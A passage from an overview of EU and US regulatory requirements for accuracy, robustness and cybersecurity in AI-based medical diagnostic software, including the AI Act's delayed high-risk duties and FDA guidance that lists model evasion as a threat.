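In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Diagnostic software is high-risk if the EU's rules on medical devices require an outside body to assess it. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no perturbation budget or pass mark, so the provider has to justify both.

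These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The June 2025 version of the FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* recommends that makers model threats, assess the risks and include the results of security tests, including attempts to break in, in their applications. The guidance covers devices in general and recommends no specific test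 for adversarial examples.

A separate FDA draft of January 2025, on software functions that use AI, comes closer because it lists model evasion among the threats makers should consider. In model evasion, an attacker alters an input to cause a wrong classification. The draft is not binding, but a maker who has tested each kind of access would already have much of the evidence needed to follow it.
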